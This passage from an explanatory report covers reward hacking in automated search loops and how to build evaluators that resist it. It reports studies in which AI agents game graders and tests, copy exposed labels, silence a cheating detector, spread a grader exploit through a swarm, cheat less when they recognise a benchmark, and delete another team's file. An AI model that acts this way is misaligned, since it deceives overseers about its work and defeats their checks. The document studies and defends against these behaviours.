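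| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The evaluator is the same in every row. A researcher who checked it on 100 ordinary candidates would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a loop that tried 10,000 would return a worthless winner almost every time. A score with a maximum can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but this makes no difference to a search that stops at 10,000 candidates. The kernel loops had a similar pattern, with typical speedups near 1.5× and false ones of 50× to 120×.

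### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true value rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Measuring true preferences at every step would have required far too many human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

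In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold model then scores the winner. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve:

```
gold score = d × (α − β × d)
d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)
```

The gold score is set to 0 for an answer chosen at random. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much selection has changed the distribution of answers. For best-of-n, d depends only on n. The coefficient α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly that gain wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

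With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so sampling seven times too many answers loses only 5% of the gain. But the proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect when the peak has passed.

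The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they later tested it with n up to 60,000. They also point out that independent normal noise can't explain the fall, for the reason given above. They attribute the lost gain in α mostly to regressional Goodhart and the decline in β mostly to extremal Goodhart, where selection finds answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and then give high scores to absurdly long ones.

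Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of picking among its answers, also gave a rise and fall, with the slightly different formula d × (α − β ln d). The same value of d meant very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Putting the number of candidates from an evolutionary loop into the best-of-n formula would therefore be a mistake, particularly since each generation builds on earlier winners.

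The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of how much replacing the evaluator helps. Training a new proxy on fresh human labels at k evenly spaced points raises the final gold score by βd ln k, so going from one proxy to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same each time. The Red Queen Gödel Machine may benefit less, because it chooses new judges using a fixed anchor and gets no fresh labels.

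A later study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A formula based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted well across proxy sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. If the gain is simply proportional to that square root, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%.

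All these results use the gold model's preferences as the ground truth, so they don't measure any gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for models that can.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy "unhackable" if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. Their main theorem concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If every policy is available, including those that choose at random, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. (Rewards that rank all policies identically, such as a reward and its double, are a trivial exception.)

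A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a policy can lead to three outcomes:

| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.8 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly but can still favor the worse policy. A policy that leads to C 80% of the time and A 20% of the time has a true reward of 1.6 and a proxy reward of 1.6. Switching to a policy that always leads to B raises the proxy reward to 1.8 and lowers the true reward to 1. Because randomized policies can mix outcomes in any proportion, the proxy has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes right, as well as their order.

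The proof relies on expected reward being linear, meaning that it is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in the weights raises one and lowers the other, and a policy that makes this change is available as long as every policy is allowed.

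Restricting the candidates can make a proxy unhackable. For example, the proxy above is unhackable if the only options are always A, always B or always C. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies and for any finite set of policies. Georgiev and colleagues considered allowing only step functions, which would exclude the irregular functions that their integration method had handled incorrectly.

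A loop tries only a finite number of candidates, and the theorem shows that some safe proxies exist for a finite set. But checking whether a particular proxy is one of them would require knowing the candidates' true values. Averaging scores over many tasks also reintroduces the mixtures. An agent that gets outcome C on eight tasks and A on two has the same averages as the random policy, even if it is deterministic.

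The definition is also very strict, since one bad step is enough to make a proxy hackable. The proxy in the example counts as hackable even though fully optimising it always leads to C, the best policy for the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The test starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and counts reward hacking only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. This seems closer to what the user of a loop wants to know, which is whether the final candidate is better than the starting one.

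### Do more capable models exploit evaluators more?

This theory applies even when candidates don't understand their evaluator. A capable model might find exploits that random variation would miss, but it might also find real solutions more often and so need exploits less. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Neither model was capable of an adversarial strategy, though, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

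*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between capability and exploitation across 13 coding agents. The agents worked on 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions. Each workspace contained a public evaluation file with the correct labels. After every round, for up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. A run counted as exploitative if the agent used the labels as a shortcut, for example by copying them into its predictions or training on them.

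Models exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, and at least once on every task. GPT-5.4 did so in 97% of its runs, while Llama 3.3 70B never did. A language model identified the exploits, and a comparison with human reviewers suggests it missed more exploits than it falsely flagged. In a smaller trial on census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% public accuracy in all five of their runs, but accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%.

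The correlation peaked at 0.77 after five rounds and was 0.72 after all 30. Capability here means an agent's average rank on the hidden data. Exploitation can itself lower that rank, because many GPT runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score. The 13 agents also came from only four families, and the Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely exploited, so the correlation could partly reflect how each company trains its models. GPT-5.4 exploited most often in the GPT family, but its final capability rank was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

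Chen and colleagues also varied the user's tone, using four agents and three tasks, with one run for each combination:

| Pressure | Typical message | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | polite encouragement | 25% | 19.7 |
| Medium | "Beat the current best." | 58% | 8.2 |
| High | urgent demands | 75% | 4.1 |
| Very high | swearing and insults | 42% | 12.2 |

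The first exploit came more than 15 rounds earlier under high pressure than under low pressure, but the most hostile messages partly reversed the effect. Each row covers only 12 runs, so the reversal could be chance. Hidden performance was best under low pressure, with an average rank of 0.92, compared with 0.33 under high pressure. An unattended loop that reports a score and asks for a higher one hundreds of times puts agents in a similar position, though without the hostility.

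An explicit instruction not to use the labels reduced exploitation from 100% of runs to 8%, or one run in 12. A gentler reminder that the labels were a held-out test reduced it only to 75%. A larger experiment, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found a similar but less complete effect. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions than without them.

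### Low rates in the newest models

In December 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models did much better on a different test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

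| | Chen and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Task | raise a machine-learning program's score over many rounds | complete ordinary agent tasks |
| What counts as cheating | using exposed evaluation labels | tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary |
| Models | 13, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 20, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Rate | 30% of all runs | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |

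The two results can both be true, because the models, tasks and definitions all differ. Gray Swan's definition is broader. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Chen and colleagues tested one temptation and applied pressure over many rounds. Nobody seems to have run the newest models on their benchmark, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from an easier test.

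Comparisons within Gray Swan's test are more informative. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but these differences are evidence against the idea that greater capability always brings more cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models from an earlier generation, found no cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5, while another model cheated 13.9% of the time. A model's capability probably determines which exploits it can find, while its training and instructions strongly influence whether it uses them.

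Benchmarks may also underestimate how often a model cheats elsewhere if the model recognises that it is being tested. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line only reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

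Selection can also make a rare exploit likely to appear in the final result. If each of 100 candidates independently has a 0.8% chance of containing an exploit, the chance that at least one does is 55%. At 4.1%, it is over 98%. A loop that keeps the top scorer may then keep the exploit, even if exploits are rare among the other candidates. The true chance depends on the evaluator, since a sound one may offer nothing to exploit. But a low average rate protects someone who runs an agent once much better than someone who runs it a thousand times and keeps the best result.

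### An exploit that spread through a swarm

Candidates can learn exploits from one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean. The instructions prohibited cheating, and every proof that passed the grader went into a library that all the agents could read. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents legitimately solved 37 of the problems in the first hour. Then a stuck agent found a flaw in the grader that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial statement without altering the conjecture's text. The exploit spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted proofs for all 71 conjectures.

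About 14% of the agents cheated, and a quarter audited the results, boycotted the work or filed complaints. The cheating began after the agents had solved more than half the problems, when the remaining ones were presumably harder. This fits the value-plus-error model, in which errors matter more once real improvements become scarce. But this was only one run, and an agent might have found the same flaw at any time.

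Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how reward hacking spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. The behaviour also carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

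In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The bug table above assumes that each candidate has the same small, independent chance of triggering the bug. In a loop that shows agents its best earlier solutions, that chance can jump as soon as one exploit enters the archive.

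## What the cases share and how to design the evaluator

In all eight loops, what a candidate could see or change shaped the exploits that appeared.

| Loop | Evaluator | What candidates could see or change | Main exploit | How people found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated evolution | simulators and test suites | their own bodies or code, and sometimes the answer files | falling over instead of walking | watching the winners | let creatures settle before timing them |
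| AlphaEvolve | mathematical checkers | marked blocks of code and earlier scores | hiding errors inside a tolerance | results that known mathematics ruled out | exact arithmetic and worst-case scoring |
| GPU kernels | comparison with PyTorch, plus a timer | often the memory that held the answers | returning the stored answer | outsiders tested the published kernels | changed inputs and a separate timer |
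| Autoresearch | validation loss after five minutes | the training code and every exact score | picking a lucky seed | gains that did not reproduce | repeated runs and a margin |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | coding benchmark, or a detector of fabricated tool use | its own code, but not the detector's | silencing the detector | examining the winning agent | hiding the detector, which helped only partly |
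| AIDE² | average of private scores | its own code and public scores | raising only the public score | comparing public and private scores | selecting on private scores |
| Anthropic's researchers | remote scoring service | test questions and exact scores | running the code they should have judged | reviewing the entries | testing methods on new tasks |
| Loops with LLM judges | language model | their own text and the judge's verdicts | convincing wrong answers | comparing verdicts with correct answers | a judge that answers first, or new judges chosen with trusted labels |

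AIDE² caught its main exploit automatically because the loop already computed private scores. In the other seven cases, people had to look at something the score didn't include, often because a result was implausibly good. Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a recent example at the AI company Poolside in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Over one weekend, a model in training gained 20% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and reached about 64%, enough for first place, but its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. The model had been finding the reference solutions in old versions of the code, which the task files still contained. Poolside removed them and then found several more layers of exploits.

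### Checkers, measurements, benchmarks and judges

The loops differ most in which faults more computation can fix. An exact checker tests the property its designers chose, so replacing a tolerance with exact arithmetic permanently removes the errors that the tolerance allowed. The remaining risk is that the designers chose the wrong property.

Speed, distance and validation loss are noisy measurements. Averaging four times as many runs halves the noise, but more runs won't correct the error from a timer that stops too early or a simulator that creates energy.

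A benchmark covers only a sample of the tasks that matter. Adding tasks makes the score depend less on luck, but it doesn't help if all the tasks contain the same shortcut, as Anthropic's harder maths and code questions did. Averaging doesn't remove a judge's biases, so someone still has to supply trusted labels.

Many loops combine these types, as the kernel evaluators do. It seems best to put as much of the goal as possible into exact checks, and to use a judge only for what nothing else can assess.

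### Designing an evaluator for a sorting routine

Suppose a company wants a faster routine for sorting lists of up to 100,000 whole numbers. Its current routine works and takes about 5 milliseconds on the longest lists. A language model proposes replacements, and the loop handles each one like this:

```
def consider(candidate, best):
    if candidate fails the validity gate: reject
    for each fresh test list:
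        if candidate(list) != trusted_sort(list): reject
    public  = median of (best's time / candidate's time) on public lists
    private = median of (best's time / candidate's time) on private lists
    if private > 1.02: candidate becomes the new best
    show the model the public result only
```

| Part | Exploit it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Validity gate | calling the existing routine, changing the timer | under a second, and some honest code rejected |
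| Correctness on fresh lists | returning an empty list, memorising the tests | about 10 seconds |
| Speed measurement | returning saved answers, working off the clock | about a second on an otherwise idle machine |
| Private selection score | tuning to the public lists | another second, and less feedback for the model |
| Final held-out test | winning by luck or by fitting the private lists | data that the search can never use |
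| Stopping rule | stopping at a lucky peak | any gains that would have come later |

At about 12 seconds per candidate, 500 candidates take less than two hours.

**The validity gate.** The gate checks that the code compiles and that nothing outside the editable block has changed. Google Cloud, in its guidance for AlphaEvolve users, also recommends scanning for functions that can reach the operating system or run hidden code. A list of forbidden names will miss some routes, so the candidate should also run in a sandbox with no network and with limits on memory and elapsed time. (A limit on processor time alone would let a sleeping program run forever.)

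The routine should return plain numbers. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of reward hacking in agent benchmarks, found evaluators that loaded an agent's answer in a file format that can contain code, so opening the answer could run the agent's code inside the evaluator.

Comparing a program's output with that of a trusted sort checks that the program kept every number and put them in order, so GenProg's empty list would fail.

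The choice of lists matters as much as the comparison. Only about one in 8,600 lists of 1,000 random 32-bit numbers contains a duplicate, so a routine that deletes duplicates would pass a test of 1,000 such lists 89% of the time. The test set therefore needs lists with many repeats, as well as empty, reversed and already sorted ones. Sorted lists can also expose routines that are very slow in the worst case. A simple version of quicksort makes about 5 billion comparisons on a sorted list of 100,000 numbers, compared with roughly 2 million on a shuffled one, so it would exceed the time limit and be rejected.

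Some routines can be checked exactly. A routine that always makes the same sequence of compare-and-swap steps provably sorts every list if it sorts every list of 0s and 1s. For lists of 16 numbers, that takes 65,536 tests.

Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds so that scores are repeatable, but a search can gradually fit a fixed set of lists. Drawing a new secret seed after each submission keeps the test fresh, and recording the seed keeps it repeatable.

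To compare speed, the evaluator times the candidate and the current best alternately on the same new lists, so a temporary slowdown of the machine affects both. It also checks the outputs of the timed runs. Google suggests running a function twice on the same input, which would catch random behaviour but not a saved answer, because that is identical both times. Google also treats a run that finishes in microseconds as suspicious, but a legitimate routine can sort ten numbers faster than that. A better lower limit is the time needed to read every number once, since no routine can sort a general list without reading it.

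If the measured ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5%, the luckiest of 500 useless changes will look about 1.5% faster. With the 2% margin, there is about a 2% chance that any of the 500 passes. The margin also rejects nearly every real improvement of 1%, which might be unacceptable for a routine that runs billions of times a day. In that case the company can do more timing runs and lower the margin.

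**The private score.** The private lists come from the company's own records, and the model never sees them or its exact score on them. Capping submissions did little to stop Anthropic's agents, so this design limits what each reply reveals. A large gap between the public and private scores is also a warning of reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) detects reward hacking this way, using tasks with a shortcut planted in the public data but not in the held-out data.

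**The final test.** After the search, the company compares the winner with its original routine on a later month's lists and on a second machine. This test should not reuse the loop's scoring code, which might contain a defect. It should also measure what the score left out, such as memory use.

More correctness tests are worth running here too. A routine that fails on one list in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and if the loop tries ten such routines, at least one will almost certainly pass. A million tests on the winner alone would probably catch a fault that affects one list in 300,000. If the company resumes the search after seeing the results, it needs new data for the next final test.

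**The stopping rule.** Before starting, the company decides to stop after 500 candidates, or earlier if 150 in a row bring no improvement. *who evaluates the evaluator* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that where a self-improving system levels off depends on both the system and how well it measures improvement. A plateau here might only mean that the remaining gains are below 2%. The loop should also pause for human review if a candidate beats the reading-time limit or suddenly doubles the speed.

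The whole evaluator needs testing before the loop starts. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent built benchmarks, and the system accepted a benchmark only if the agent's own reference solution scored at least 0.9 on it. The sorting evaluator should likewise accept a slow but correct routine and give the current routine a ratio of about 1.00 against itself. It should reject routines that return nothing, return the list unchanged, delete duplicates or reuse an old answer.

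### Penalties, gates and partial credit

The sorting evaluator rejects any routine that makes a mistake. Suppose it instead awarded two points for each of five correctness tests and added the speedup. A correct routine that runs at twice the current speed would score 10 + 2 = 12. One that deletes duplicates fails one test but runs at five times the current speed, so it would score 8 + 5 = 13. The broken routine loses 2 points for the failed test but gains 3 for speed, so the search would keep it.

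Google Cloud warns about this and advises increasing the penalty substantially. With a penalty of four points per test, the correct routine beats the broken one 22 to 21. But if the search finds another broken routine that runs at ten times the speed, it will score 26.

A larger penalty is safe only if it exceeds the most that any violation could gain. For two circles in a square, the amount that overlapping can add to the score has a known limit. A sorting routine that returns immediately could appear 100,000 times faster, so subtracting 10,000 points would still leave it far ahead.

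Google Cloud also suggests scores such as −10,000 for programs that fail validation. This works if −10,000 replaces the whole score, but it can fail if the evaluator subtracts 10,000 from a total that still includes the speedup. Google's other suggestion is to tell the model that violations are invalid regardless of score. That may reduce bad proposals, but the evaluator has to apply the same rule.

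The same guidance recommends partial credit. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8, and Google advises treating even hard constraints as soft ones, so that a near miss scores higher than a complete failure. This helps most when the loop has no working program to start from. In *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011), for example, the search started from random programs and scored each by how close its output was to the sorted list, from −1 for reversed to 1 for sorted.

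Partial credit has to reward progress toward the goal, and measures that seem reasonable can fail to do this. *Computational Complexity Results for Genetic Programming and the Sorting Problem* (2011) lists another measure, the number of items in the correct position. If the numbers 2 to 50 come first and 1 comes last, this measure gives zero, although moving one number would sort the list. A linear version of the distance score gives about 0.84. But programs can exploit the distance score if they can write any numbers they like. On a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 50, leaving the list alone scores about −0.33 on average, while replacing every number with 25 scores 0.

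The two pieces of advice are compatible if partial credit only ranks failed programs against one another:

```
if any test fails: score = share of tests passed − 1
otherwise:         score = speedup
```

A program that passes four of five tests now scores −0.2, and it can't outscore a correct program however fast it runs. Failed programs still score higher the more tests they pass, which gives the search a way to improve them. But they also take up space in the archive, including any that pass four tests by memorising them.

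For the company's task, a plain gate is better because the starting routine already works. A gate also makes sense when a violation makes the result useless or when nobody can bound how much a violation might raise the score. Partial credit is worth the risk when correct programs are so rare that a gate would reject everything.

A gate can also keep the loop from building on a version that only looks good. In one of Li and colleagues' benchmark-building runs, the fifth version looked like the hardest so far, with one AI solver scoring only 47.4. Language-model judges found that its tasks were not feasible, so the loop went back to the third version. By the eighth version, the loop had a benchmark that passed every check, and the same solver scored 43.5 on it.

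Even when there is no constraint to break, a weighted sum can favor one large gain over consistent improvement. A routine that is ten times faster on long lists and half as fast on short and medium ones has an average speedup of 3.67×, which beats a routine that doubles the speed on all three. Google suggests lowering the weight of the dominant part and allowing two or three trial runs to get the weights right. The geometric mean, which Anthropic's follow-up used, is 1.36× for the first routine and 2× for the second, so it needs less tuning.

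### Finding exploits afterwards

Even a careful evaluator will have faults, so it matters how reliably anyone can find an exploit after the run. Li and colleagues built HackBench at Meta to test whether language models can find exploits by reading the full record of an agent's work. It contains 169 runs on 13 machine-learning research tasks. In 41 of the runs, the agent cheated on its own. For the other 128, a language model inserted a cheat into an existing run and adjusted the later output to match. The median run has 264 commands, and the median number of commands that are part of a cheat is one.

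The monitor has to identify the exact commands used to cheat. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged commands that were part of the cheat, with recall, the share of the cheat's commands that it flagged. If the cheat is a single command and the monitor flags it along with one unrelated command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 64.88, and six of the eight models scored below 53.

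Claude Opus 5 may have noticed a problem in some runs but flagged the wrong command, so it didn't necessarily miss a third of the cheating runs. Every run in HackBench contains a cheat, so the results also don't show how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent. If 10 of 500 runs contain cheats and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest, people will have to read about 25 honest runs in addition to any cheating runs it flags.

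More encouragingly, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that language-model judges were highly effective at recognising unambiguous cheating on programming problems, such as writing the test answers into the code, and that held-out tests added little. These cheats were probably much easier to find than one command in a long research project. Agents may also cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents on a security benchmark worked together against the benchmark's scorer.

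Better records make reward hacking easier to confirm. *BenchShield* reports reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs, but the ordinary logs were almost never enough to establish whether an attempt had affected the score. Establishing that required both inspecting the benchmark's code and recording more while the agent ran. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants loopholes and monitors them, so every detection is certain, but the agent may use other loopholes that nobody is monitoring. The sorting company could likewise plant and monitor a fake answer file that no legitimate routine needs to open.

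NIST, the US standards institute, searched the records of its own past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that cheating accounted for successful solutions in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular software flaw. They count as cheating any solution that defeats the purpose of the measurement, whether or not the model understood it was breaking a rule. This definition is also right for a loop, because selection rewards an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one.

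NIST advises evaluators to have several language models review transcripts, and to give those models a description of the intended solution. People can then check the flagged cases and use disagreements between the models to clarify the rules. NIST also suggests closing loopholes in advance by protecting the files used in scoring, deleting old versions of code that reveal the answer, and adding hidden tests. It now runs its own coding evaluations offline.

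It also recommends stating the evaluator's rules exactly and enforcing them as stated. Rules can be too strict as well as too loose. NIST had told agents not to look up any further details about a software flaw, which ruled out downloading and studying the program's source code, as human security researchers normally do. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up existing analyses or attacks.

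This advice is for one-off evaluations, where people can discard a cheating run. In a loop, later candidates may descend from a cheating one, so the archive needs to record every candidate's parents. People can then remove the cheating candidate and all its descendants, and restart from the last sound version.

### What people still have to do

The most important human task is to decide what to measure. Li and colleagues tested how well an agent could do this by asking it to create benchmarks for other research agents. When the agent chose everything itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the resulting benchmark, which left almost no room to tell strong agents apart. On two other benchmarks, scores were 83.1 and 90.7 when a researcher gave the agent a one-sentence brief, and fell to 65.9 and 84.4 when the researcher gave it a detailed brief with selected source material.

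The undirected result comes from a single run on a subject the agent picked, so it's a rough comparison. The difference between short and detailed briefs on the same subjects is better evidence that specific direction helps. The judges had also checked these benchmarks for validity, which matters because a harder benchmark isn't always more useful.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves the mathematician using AlphaEvolve to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics, interpret the constructions and supply the proofs. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but their knowledge still affected the search. On a problem related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve did much better once they told it that a smaller set was possible.

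People also have to respond when the loop pauses, check the winner, and decide whether to use it. Srikanth and colleagues found their evolved agents complex and hard to interpret, with parts that may do nothing. This makes the agents harder to fit into an existing product. The sorting company could face a smaller version of this problem if its winner is 4% faster but replaces 40 lines of familiar code with 600 that nobody on the team can explain.
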